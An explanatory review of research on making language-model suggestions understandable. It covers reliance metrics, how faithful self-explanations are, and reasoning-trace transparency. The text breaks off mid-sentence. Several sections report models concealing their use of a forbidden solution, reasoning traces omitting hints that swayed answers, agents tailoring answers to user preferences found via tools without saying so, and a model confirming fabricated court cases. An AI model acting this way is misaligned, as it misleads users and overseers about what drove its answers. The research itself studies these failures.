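# Making the suggestions of language and multimodal models understandable to the people who act on them

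## What it means to understand a suggestion, and how it is measured

People ask large language models about symptoms, debts, contracts and job offers, and doctors, loan officers and lawyers use the same models to support their own decisions. In most of these cases, the model gives a suggestion, which may be an answer, a recommendation or a proposed action, and a person decides what to do with it. An explanation is anything that comes with the suggestion to help that person see why the model made it or whether it is right. Researchers in explainable AI build such explanations, and others in a related line of research test how they affect people's decisions.

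Suppose someone photographs a dark spot on their forearm, writes that it has been there for years, and asks a model whether to worry. The model answers that the spot is probably a harmless growth and that a visit to the doctor can wait. To use that answer sensibly, the person needs to know several things:

- What the suggestion rests on. It may rest on the even border in the photograph, or only on the words "for years". To find out, researchers compute an attribution, a score of how much each part of the input influenced the output. With images they also look for visual grounding, which ties what the model says to the part of the picture that shows it.
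- How sure the model is, and whether its stated confidence means anything. A model has good calibration if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence turn out to be right.
- What would change the answer. If the message had said "since the spring", would the model still advise waiting? A slightly changed input of this kind is a counterfactual.
- What to do now: wait, take another photograph in a month or book an appointment, and which change in the spot should cut the waiting short.

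A model's answer does not by itself provide these things. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it on huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of a text, and it writes an answer by repeating that prediction many times. A multimodal model also accepts images, which it turns into numbers and processes together with the words. Both kinds of model produce their answers through a vast amount of arithmetic, in which no step has a label such as "border of the spot".

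Users can ask a model to explain its suggestion. The resulting self-explanation is generated in the same way as any other text the model writes. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the model has no access at that point to the process behind its answer, so genuine introspection is unlikely. Many models also produce a reasoning trace, intermediate text that comes before the answer and that users see in full or in summary. Because the trace comes first, it can shape the answer, but it is not necessarily a complete record of what did.

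### Two meanings of "why"

Explaining why a spot on the skin is harmless is different from explaining why a model called it harmless. A dermatology textbook could give the first explanation without mentioning a model, and most of what a chatbot writes to support its answers is of this kind. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They treat the supporting details in a response as an account of why the answer is correct, and make no assumption about whether the model reached the answer that way.

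Which of the two a person needs depends on what they want to check. Someone with a spot on their arm mainly wants to know whether the answer is true, so reasons they can check against the photograph or a medical source are enough. An auditor who wants to know whether a bank's model treats applicants fairly needs the account of the model, because good reasons for refusing a loan don't help if they played no part in the refusal.

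*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats faithfulness, plausibility and utility as complementary properties of explanations. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what determined the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing and sensible the explanation looks to a person. Utility is how much it helps a person reach a goal, such as a correct decision. An explanation can have one of these properties without the others.

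The familiar danger is an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. A model might advise a bank against a loan and write that the applicant's debts are high for their income. The loan officer finds this sensible and turns away a good customer, but the debts were ordinary and the applicant's postcode had tipped the output. An explanation can also be faithful but unusable. A full printout of the computation behind the same advice would leave nothing out, but it would be billions of numbers long and no loan officer could use it. Herrewijnen and colleagues make a milder version of this point when they write that an explanation may track the model's process and still be too technical to support a decision.

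An explanation can be useful without being faithful or plausible, and the materials for Kim and colleagues' experiment contain an example. The researchers asked ChatGPT to argue for answers they had picked in advance, some of them wrong. In one of the resulting texts, ChatGPT argued that skin contains more water than the lungs, but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. This cannot be a faithful account of why the model chose "skin", because the researchers chose it. It is also implausible to anyone who reads to the end. But readers can get the right answer from the figures, and participants followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself.

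An explanation can faithfully report how a model reached a wrong diagnosis, though faithfulness is often confused with correctness. Plausibility depends partly on the reader, which is also often overlooked. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. A plausibility score from one group of readers is therefore weak evidence of how plausible another group would find the explanation.

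### The advice-taking experiment

For decisions, the usual measure of utility is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and rejecting its suggestion when it is wrong. Overreliance means following the model when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting its suggestion when it is right. These terms describe what people do, regardless of how they feel about the model. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) give an example of overreliance in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, where a programmer accepts generated code with a security hole.

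Researchers measure people's understanding of a suggestion with a set-up borrowed from older work on how people take advice from each other. In that work, a "judge" hears an "advisor" and then decides; here, the AI is the advisor. The researchers choose cases with known right answers, including some that the model gets wrong. In the sequential version, participants first answer alone, then see the model's suggestion with or without an explanation, and then keep or change their answer. Different groups see different explanations, and the differences between the groups show what each explanation added. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used the sequential version.

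The informative cases are those in which the participant's first answer differs from the suggestion. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts them into four outcomes:

| First answer | Model's suggestion | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the model's | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the model's | Correct reliance on the AI |
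| Wrong | Right | Keeps the answer | Incorrect self-reliance (a form of underreliance) |

If the person and the model agreed from the start, the final answer does not show whether the person relied on the model. Researchers handle such cases differently, which makes published figures hard to compare. When a person starts with a wrong answer and the model suggests the same one, the older convention counts this as overreliance, while a newer one, from 2023, excludes the case. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each convention. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) also considers only cases of initial disagreement. Among these, it measures overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that users switch to.

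In the concurrent version, the participant sees the case and the suggestion together and answers once. This is closer to ordinary use, where people rarely write down a diagnosis before asking. In the sequential version, people may also cling to their first answer because they have already given it, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. The concurrent version avoids this problem, but it doesn't reveal what the participant would have answered alone. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) addresses this limitation with a control group that never sees the model. The share of that group whose answers differ from the suggestion shows how much the advice could change decisions, and the difference between the two groups' decisions shows how much it did.

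The experiment fits some uses of language models badly because it requires a right answer, a single piece of advice and a moment of decision. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a long conversation about whether to change careers has none of these, and that a user may adopt one argument from a response but reject its conclusion. They propose following users across the turns of a conversation, recording whether they open the sources, and asking them days or weeks later how things turned out. Another weakness is that the participants in 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review were novices, often crowd workers with nothing at stake in the task.

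### When a person and a model together beat the model

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines two numbers that describe how people handle advice in such an experiment. The agreement rate, *a*, is the share of correct suggestions that users follow. Error recovery, *r*, is the share of wrong suggestions that users reject and replace with the right answer. If there are only two options, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, but with five possible diagnoses a user can reject the model's wrong diagnosis and then pick another wrong one.

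If the model is right in a share *p* of cases, the accuracy of the final decisions follows by simple accounting:

joint accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*r*

The left-hand product covers the cases in which the model was right and the user agreed, and the other covers those in which the model was wrong and the user corrected the error. These are the only two ways to reach a correct decision. In Cohen and colleagues' data on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the model was right 60% of the time, and participants who saw its written explanations had an agreement rate of 89.2% and an error recovery of 47.5%. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475, or about 0.725, which matches the 72.5% accuracy they report.

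A better model might have *p* = 0.8, and its user *a* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.3. Out of 100 suggestions, 80 are right, and the user follows 72 of them. The user also repairs 6 of the 20 wrong ones. That makes 78 correct decisions (0.78), two fewer than the model would have reached alone, because the user rejected eight right suggestions and repaired only six wrong ones.

The general condition comes from asking when joint accuracy exceeds *p*. Subtracting *p*·*a* from both sides of *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*r* > *p* leaves

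(1 − *p*)·*r* > *p*·(1 − *a*)

In words, the errors the user repairs must outnumber the correct suggestions the user discards. Schoeffer and colleagues derive the same result for yes-or-no decisions. In the example, *r* would have to rise above 0.4.

The condition becomes harder to meet as models improve. At *p* = 0.8, rejecting one more percentage point of the correct suggestions cancels the gain from catching and fixing four more percentage points of the errors. At *p* = 0.95 the ratio is nineteen to one, and a user who rejects more than about 5% of the correct suggestions cannot beat the model even by fixing every mistake. The participants in the LSAT study beat a model that was right 60% of the time, a rate the researchers had set through their choice of questions. With the same *a* and *r* and a model that is right 90% of the time, they would reach about 85%, which is worse than the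 model alone. People may well behave differently with a better model, but the calculation is a reason to be careful with any claim that an explanation made people "better than the AI".

A person using a model can be less accurate than the model alone, and both can still contribute something valuable. If the user in the example would have had an accuracy of 0.60 without the model, 0.78 is a large gain. The comparison with the model alone matters most when letting the model decide is a real option.

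Joint accuracy is also misleading on its own. A user who accepts every suggestion without thinking has *a* = 1 and *r* = 0, which gives 0.80 in the example, a higher score than that of the user who was at least trying to check. An explanation that merely made people more compliant would therefore look like an improvement. The overall rate of following suggestions is no better a measure. Schoeffer and colleagues consider ten yes-or-no decisions in which the model is right on seven and the user follows seven suggestions. They show that the user can get anywhere from 40% to 100% of the decisions right, depending on which suggestions they follow. Someone who followed 70% of the suggestions at random would expect to get 58% right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds the difference between how often and how well people follow advice into its definition. It separates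 the loss due to following the model too much or too little from the loss due to failing to tell good advice from bad.

### Why ratings are no substitute

It is much easier to ask people how far they trust a system, how satisfied they are with an explanation or how well they understood it. Most of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review collected such ratings alongside behaviour. But trust is an attitude to a system as a whole, while appropriate reliance depends on telling one case from another. More trust tends to raise *a* and lower *r*, and whether that helps depends on *p*, which the rating does not measure. People also rely on systems they do not trust, for instance under time pressure.

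Satisfaction fails in a more basic way. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people practise choosing the best age to start drawing Social Security, the American state pension. One group received explanations with real information about the choice, another received empty ones that told them nothing new, and a third received none. In a later test without help, the people who had received real explanations made smaller errors than those who had received empty ones. The two groups were equally satisfied. (On size of error, the advantage over no explanation at all fell just short of statistical significance, though this group did earn larger bonuses for accuracy than either of the others.)

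Ratings of individual answers are no better as a measure of understanding. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 308 people rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. When the response had an explanation but no sources, correct answers scored 5.52 on average and wrong ones 5.51. In one of Cohen and colleagues' studies, 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages, and seeing an explanation after the model's answer raised their confidence but did not change their accuracy. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites earlier work in which users preferred and trusted the interface that gave them worse results.

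Ratings and performance sometimes agree. On the LSAT questions, the explanations that people rated highest also helped them most, but no one could have known this from the ratings alone.

Forward simulation is a behavioural test of understanding in which people predict what a model will output. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave this test to 200 people, who saw line charts with highlights that supposedly marked what a simulated AI had used to classify them. Each person had 20 practice rounds with feedback and then 20 without. The study varied how closely the highlights matched the true basis of the classification, from 100% down to 55%. The test is imperfect, since some participants predicted well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. It still showed a weakness of self-report, because people's ratings correlated with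 their ability to predict only when the highlights were fully correct. People usually cannot tell whether a real model's explanation is fully correct.

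## The reasons a model gives for its own suggestion

When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model runs again on the conversation so far. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the resulting explanation is an output like any other, with no special standing as a report on the earlier answer. A true account would have to draw on information the model cannot access, such as its training data, its weights or the values it computed while producing the answer. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases such as Westlaw.

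A model can also give its explanation before its answer. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) covers both orders. An explanation that comes first can steer the answer, whereas one that comes afterward can only be fitted to it. On mathematical problems, explaining first often improves the answer. Sarkar thinks the order doesn't change the basic problem.

Developers cannot easily check the reasons a model gives against its real ones. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that developers do not understand how models do most of the things they do. In one case, though, the company's researchers were able to trace how its model Claude adds two numbers. They found two processes running side by side, one estimating the sum and the other working out the last digit. Claude, however, explained that it had carried the one, as children learn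 to do at school.

A model's explanation of its own answer may still be true. The same network produced both, and whatever led it to the answer may also lead it to the real reasons, but nothing in the process guarantees this. Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this early on, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by adding text to the prompt that suggested a particular answer. As *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts, the models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their written reasoning did not mention it.

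### What training rewards

After training a model on large amounts of text, developers usually train it further on human preferences. A second model, called a reward model, scores the responses in place of human judges, and the developers adjust the first model towards responses that score well. Because the score is based only on the text, it can reflect how well an explanation reads but not whether it is faithful.

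In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, algebra problems and a "math book" of worked solutions. The book included the solution to the problem the model was asked to solve, but the prompt told the model not to use it. The researchers tested whether the model used it anyway by replacing that solution with one to an unrelated problem. Accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher with the original solution in the book, but the share of responses that acknowledged using the book differed by only 1.6 points.

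The researchers then used a reward model to pick the best of up to 16 responses. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, and acknowledgements fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The reward model gave correct answers high scores but lowered the score if the response acknowledged looking. Training the model on the reward model's choices widened the gap between use and acknowledgement in most comparisons. The problem shrank when the researchers also gave the reward model the result of the swap.

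The set-up is artificial in that hiding the use of the solution earns a higher reward only because using it is banned. But real deployments have similar bans. A lender might tell its model to ignore nationality, and a reward model would then give higher scores to explanations that don't mention it, whether or not nationality affected the advice.

Training can also make a model's explanations more faithful. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words into questions and checked whether the answer changed. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model's answer is that Jordan wants to be helpful. When "secretly" is inserted, the answer becomes that Jordan wants to take credit, so a faithful explanation should mention "secretly". The researchers rewarded two 8-billion-parameter models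 for mentioning an inserted word or phrase if it had changed the answer and for leaving it out if it had not. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664.

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the models to predict which insertions changed their answers, but their explanations still left those words out. Disclosure also carried over poorly from one kind of insertion to another. Of the two models trained on random words, only one improved at disclosing the influence of a user's stated bias, and training on user bias did not help with random words.

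### Predicting a model from its explanation

Planted hints have become a weaker test because they change newer models' answers less often. When a hint doesn't change the answer, it has no influence for the explanation to reveal. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a four-step test of whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

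1. The reference model, which is the one under test, receives a case and gives an answer with an explanation.
2. The researchers choose a counterfactual. In most of the datasets, this is another record that differs from the original in at most two features.
3. A predictor, which is another language model, sees the original case, the answer and the counterfactual. It predicts the reference model's new answer twice, once without the explanation and once with it.
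4. The reference model answers the counterfactual, which shows whether the predictions were right.

In one of their cases, an employee in her thirties has a low salary, an entry-level job and less than two years at the company. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would soon leave. GPT-5.2 attributed this mainly to her short time at the company, and Sonnet 4.5 to the low pay and junior post for someone of her age and education. In the counterfactual, she has a postgraduate degree and has been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2's explanation suggested that its answer would change, Sonnet's suggested that its answer would not, and both turned out to be right. When the researchers swapped the two explanations, all five predictors wrongly predicted both models' answers.

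The score, normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor is right in 0.70 of cases without explanations and 0.79 with them. The improvement is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain means that the explanations made predictions worse.

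Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, employment, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. The gain was positive for every model and ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. They also counted how often an explanation was "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the counterfactual wrong after reading it. Some of the results:

| Reference model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | Highly misleading |
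|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Very small models gave poor explanations for their own suggestions. Above a modest size, larger or stronger models did not reliably give better ones, and more time to reason helped little.

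Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it, so the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This advantage is evidence of some self-knowledge, and it held even for the Gemma 3 models, which have no reasoning trace to draw on. But the other models' explanations produced roughly 90% of the gain. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Most of the benefit therefore comes from reasons that another model could have guessed from the case and the answer.

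Part of the improvement also comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to overestimate how often the answer would change. When the reference model kept its answer, predictors without an explanation wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the predictor. Explanations cut this to between 12% and 20%. All the predictors were language models, so the results don't show how much a person would learn from the same explanations.

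The gain varied widely by subject, with 42.8% on diabetes cases and only 6.0% on moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. In one dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail. It can hit a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose the barrier and explained that the car should not actively swerve into people. With the genders swapped, so that the women were in the car and the men on the crossing, both models chose to swerve and kill the men, contrary to the principle they had stated.

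Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a similarly flawed explanation when it predicted that a white, never-married female manager earned more than $50,000. It called her occupation the dominant factor, but reversed the prediction when she was Black and divorced, though its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Such cases are alarming but were not typical of the income data. In that data, changing a person's race, sex or age did not make a highly misleading explanation more likely, while changing their education made one about 1.6 times as likely. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most failures reflect difficulty in putting complicated criteria into words, not an attempt to hide bias.

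They also followed one family of open models, Olmo 3, through training. The gain rose during the later stages, which include training on preferences. This seems to contradict Ferreira and colleagues, but the Olmo models, unlike those in that study, had no forbidden shortcut to conceal. Mayne and colleagues leave open how faithful explanations are when a model has a reason to misreport.

A single explanation is evidence of how the model would treat a similar case, and relying on it is better than guessing. But it may be one of the roughly 6% to 8% that misled every predictor, and a reader could not have identified those from the dilemma answers. The model's stated confidence is a slight clue. For Claude Opus 4.5, explanations improved prediction accuracy by 16.8 points when the model reported high confidence and by 8.9 points when it reported medium confidence. But across all the models, high-confidence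 answers were correct no more often than medium-confidence ones.

### Whether the named factors mattered

Users often ask more specifically for the main factors behind a suggestion. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the bank BNY, tests whether the factors a model names are the ones that influenced its suggestion. It distinguishes necessary factors from sufficient ones. The person who asked about a spot on their arm wrote that it had been there "for years". Those words are necessary if the model's advice changes when the user removes them, and sufficient if the model gives the same advice when they are all the information it has about the spot.

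In the main task, a model received an invented client profile with 18 fields, such as age, assets and financial goals. It chose one of 13 financial advisors for the client and named the three fields that had influenced the choice most. The researchers then changed one field to the most different valid value, left the rest alone and asked three more times. For sufficiency they kept one field, marked the other 17 as unknown and again asked three times. The scores are simple proportions:

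necessity = runs in which the output changed / all valid runs

sufficiency = runs in which the output stayed the same / all valid runs

In another task, the models rated how risky a prompt was from 1 to 5, and the researchers removed or kept single risky passages. They tested eight set-ups: Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort.

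| Average over the eight set-ups | Choosing an advisor | Rating a prompt's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the model's ranking with necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation of the model's ranking with sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| An unnamed factor beat the weakest named one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed factor beat the weakest named one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the model had ranked its three factors exactly by their measured influence, and 0 would mean no relation. The rankings are therefore informative but rough. In the advisor task, changing the factor that the model named first altered its choice in 73% of runs on average, compared with 58% and 48% for the factors named second and third. But changing the strongest factor that the model had *not* named altered the choice in 70% of runs.

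That last figure probably overstates the influence of the unnamed factors. Each profile has 15 of them, each with only three runs, and the highest of 15 noisy scores will often be high by luck. The prompts in the risk task had at most four risky passages, which left few unnamed factors to compare, and the rate of omissions was much lower. Even so, a user should not read "because of your age, assets and goals" as a complete list.

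The models were much better at identifying what matters in general. Across all the profiles, the fields they named most often were also the most influential, with a correlation of 0.90 for necessity. A self-explanation may therefore be a good guide to what usually drives such recommendations, but less so to what drove a particular one. More reasoning improved the choice of factors. In the advisor task, GPT-5.4 left out a factor with a higher sufficiency score in 76% of responses without reasoning and in 40% at the highest reasoning setting. The order of the factors improved less steadily.

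Anyone can run a rough version of the necessity test by starting a new conversation, changing the named factor and asking again. Repeating the original question first helps, because the answer may vary even when the question stays the same. The stated reasons do vary. When Pawar and colleagues asked a model the same question again, almost a quarter of the positions in its list of three reasons changed, even though it had to choose from a fixed list.

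### The smallest edit that would flip the answer

A model can also explain its answer with a counterfactual, by saying what would have had to be different for it to answer otherwise. This claim can be checked. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) first had a model classify a text, for instance a film review as positive or negative. They then asked it to edit the text as little as possible so that the classification would flip, and gave the edited text back to the same model to classify. The flip rate is the share of edits that changed the model's answer.

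In a worked example, a reviewer calls a film dull and predictable and says it failed to engage the audience. The model classifies the review as negative, rewrites it to describe the film as engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising, and then classifies the new version as positive.

The study covers ten models from two older families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and the flip rate rose sharply with model size. On film reviews, it went from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. On the other task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the largest models reached 89% and 94%. Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points.

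One variant of the prompt shows that an explanation can become more plausible without becoming more faithful. The researchers asked the models to list the words responsible for the classification and then edit only those words. The edits usually became smaller and overlapped more with the words that human annotators had marked as evidence, but they did not flip the answer more reliably. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the flip rate on film reviews fell from 92% to 82%.

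A high flip rate is also less impressive than it looks, because an edit can change more than it needs to. The edit in the worked example replaces every negative phrase in the review, so almost any classifier would change its answer, and the reader doesn't learn which phrase mattered. Kalyvas and colleagues found that the edits stayed fairly close to the original texts, but they don't claim that these were the smallest edits that would have worked.

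*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), which has the same first author as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, examines this gap. It reports a trade-off when models edit an input to flip their own answer. The edits that reliably flip it are larger than necessary, while small edits often fail. Models did not try to predict their own behaviour when writing these edits, and telling them to do so brought no significant improvement. Suppose a model advises against a loan for someone who earns $30,000. Saying that $300,000 would have been enough would be true but useless. The applicant could use the information that $32,000 would have been enough, but models tend to get statements of this kind wrong.

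If a user gives the edited input back to the model and the answer flips, they learn that these changes together are enough to flip it, but not whether fewer would have been enough. If the answer stays the same, the explanation was false for that case.

### The dispute over the tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that tests of this kind suit self-explanations, because most of them change the input and observe the output. They argue that this method, which researchers developed for simpler models, rests on assumptions that fail for language models. One assumption is that a model's predictions reveal its reasoning, but a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Another is that similar inputs should lead to similar decisions, but removing a comma can change an answer. A third is that each part of the input contributes separately, but a language model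 may instead rely on what it learned in training and still predict a sentiment after all the emotional words are gone.

These objections are fair, but they apply more to some tests than others. Mayne and colleagues measured the effect of randomness. For Qwen 3 32B, an ideal predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached a gain of 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall. Their counterfactuals also mostly come from existing records and follow the same template as the originals, which makes an accidental effect of wording less likely. Such an effect is more likely in the flip test, where the model writes the edited text itself and may react to quirks of its own style.

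The necessity scores assume that each factor contributes separately, which is a real weakness. If a client's age and retirement plans both favor the same advisor, changing either one may not change the suggestion, and both would look unimportant. The example of the missing emotional words is less damaging, because Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves accept that an answer staying the same after the words credited for it are removed is evidence that the explanation was unfaithful. They also do not discuss prediction tests, so their paper does not really address the strongest opposing evidence.

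Sarkar's objection concerns mechanism, while all of these tests concern behaviour, so both sides can be right. Self-explanations carry some information about what a model will do in similar cases, but they can be quite wrong about how it does it. For example, someone who believes that Claude adds by carrying the one will predict its sums correctly and still be wrong about how it adds. A user who wonders whether the advice would be different for an older patient needs information about the model's behaviour.

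How informative these explanations are also depends on the task. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examined models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. The models' self-explanations were fluent and took little computation to produce, but they were only weakly faithful. They were sometimes less faithful when the answer was wrong, which is when a user would need them most. Methods that compute influence from outside the model were substantially more reliable but required much more computation.

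Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating a model's self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. For example, a model might set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. They also insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which seems too strong for arguments that people can check for themselves, like those about the spot on the arm. But the claim does hold for a loan applicant who pays off a debt because the model gave it as the reason for its advice. If the advice was actually based on the applicant's postcode, paying off the debt won't change it.

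## Showing users the model's reasoning steps

Unlike a reason written afterwards, a reasoning trace can shape the answer, because everything in it becomes part of the input for the text that follows. In an example from Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, Claude looks for the largest number that divides both 1071 and 462. In the trace, it divides 1071 by 462, which leaves a remainder of 147, then 462 by 147, which leaves 21, and then 147 by 21, which leaves nothing. By the time Claude gives the answer, 21, it has already written down every number it needs.

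Researchers first had models write out their steps to improve the answers, and only later used the steps as explanations for users. A trace can still be unfaithful, and Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which this happens:

- The model's internal computation may already have fixed the answer, so that the trace only justifies it. Planted hints like those of Turpin and colleagues can reveal this.
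- The model may need the extra computation that comes with writing a long text, while the words themselves don't describe that computation. Researchers test for this by altering the trace and seeing whether the answers get worse.
- The exact wording may carry information that a human reader cannot see. If accuracy drops when researchers reword the trace without changing its meaning, the wording was doing hidden work.

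### What users of current products see

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not show the raw reasoning traces of their main models. Anthropic returns a summary written by a different model, and for its recent models, developers must request it. OpenAI and Google also return only summaries, and only on request. Users of an app built on one of these models therefore see a summary or nothing, depending on the app's developer. Asking the model to write out its reasoning in the answer may not help, because several Claude models can refuse.

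The providers withhold raw traces because competitors could train their own models on them, and because a trace can contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. The full trace is available with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show it to end users. It recommends a screened summary like the one in ChatGPT.

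A summary of a model's reasoning may be of little use for checking its answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, the question is "What is the capital of France?" The summary describes the answer as a well-known fact, and the rest is mostly about tone, such as keeping the reply brief and perhaps hinting at the city's charm. Nothing in it would help a reader check that the answer is Paris.

Anthropic is testing short progress updates from agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. Between actions, an agent might report that it has found an expired login token and is now editing a certain file. Some agents also present a plan and wait for the user to approve it.

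### Hints that change the answer

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of reasoning traces. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so users can't assume that a long trace is complete.

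Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It gets the same question with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer, for instance that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the trace and judges whether the answer depends on the hint according to the trace.

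The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced cases that pass the last step. It was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size had little to do with the rate, and the kind of hint mattered more. When the hint was an answer key obtained without authorization, 79.4% of the traces passed. The rate fell to 53.9% for the professor's opinion and to 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. The last two hints are the closest to ordinary use, in which people mention what their doctor thinks or what the chatbot told them last week.

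These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint, so they mean little without a description of the test. Young also used a looser method, which began by searching the traces for phrases such as "professor believes". On the same cases, the rate for the professor hint was 97.3% with this method instead of 53.9%. Almost all the traces apparently mentioned the professor, but many did not give the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic experiment. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

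The difference between the trace and the answer may matter more to users than the exact rate. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn that the hint played a part. A summary of the trace might or might not mention it. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but a passing reference to the user's own opinion may not count as a key idea.

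*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the premise of these tests, arguing that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to an argument for C that it would otherwise have missed, and the trace might report that argument accurately. This is a reasonable objection to calling every trace that omits the hint unfaithful. But a patient who wants an independent second opinion still needs to know that the first opinion steered the answer.

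### Preferences that an agent finds for itself

Users can see the hints in prompts they write, but an agent also reads emails, notes and browser histories, which can reveal what the user would like to hear. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 open-weight models on such cases. In one, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model can tell from the user's messages or a short profile which side the user favors. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. They checked whether the answer took the user's side and whether the trace recorded a decision to adapt the answer to the user.

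With all 15 models, the trace recorded this decision less often when the information came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Traces also recorded it less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw messages than when a summary stated it outright. The share of all answers that follow the preference without any record of it is

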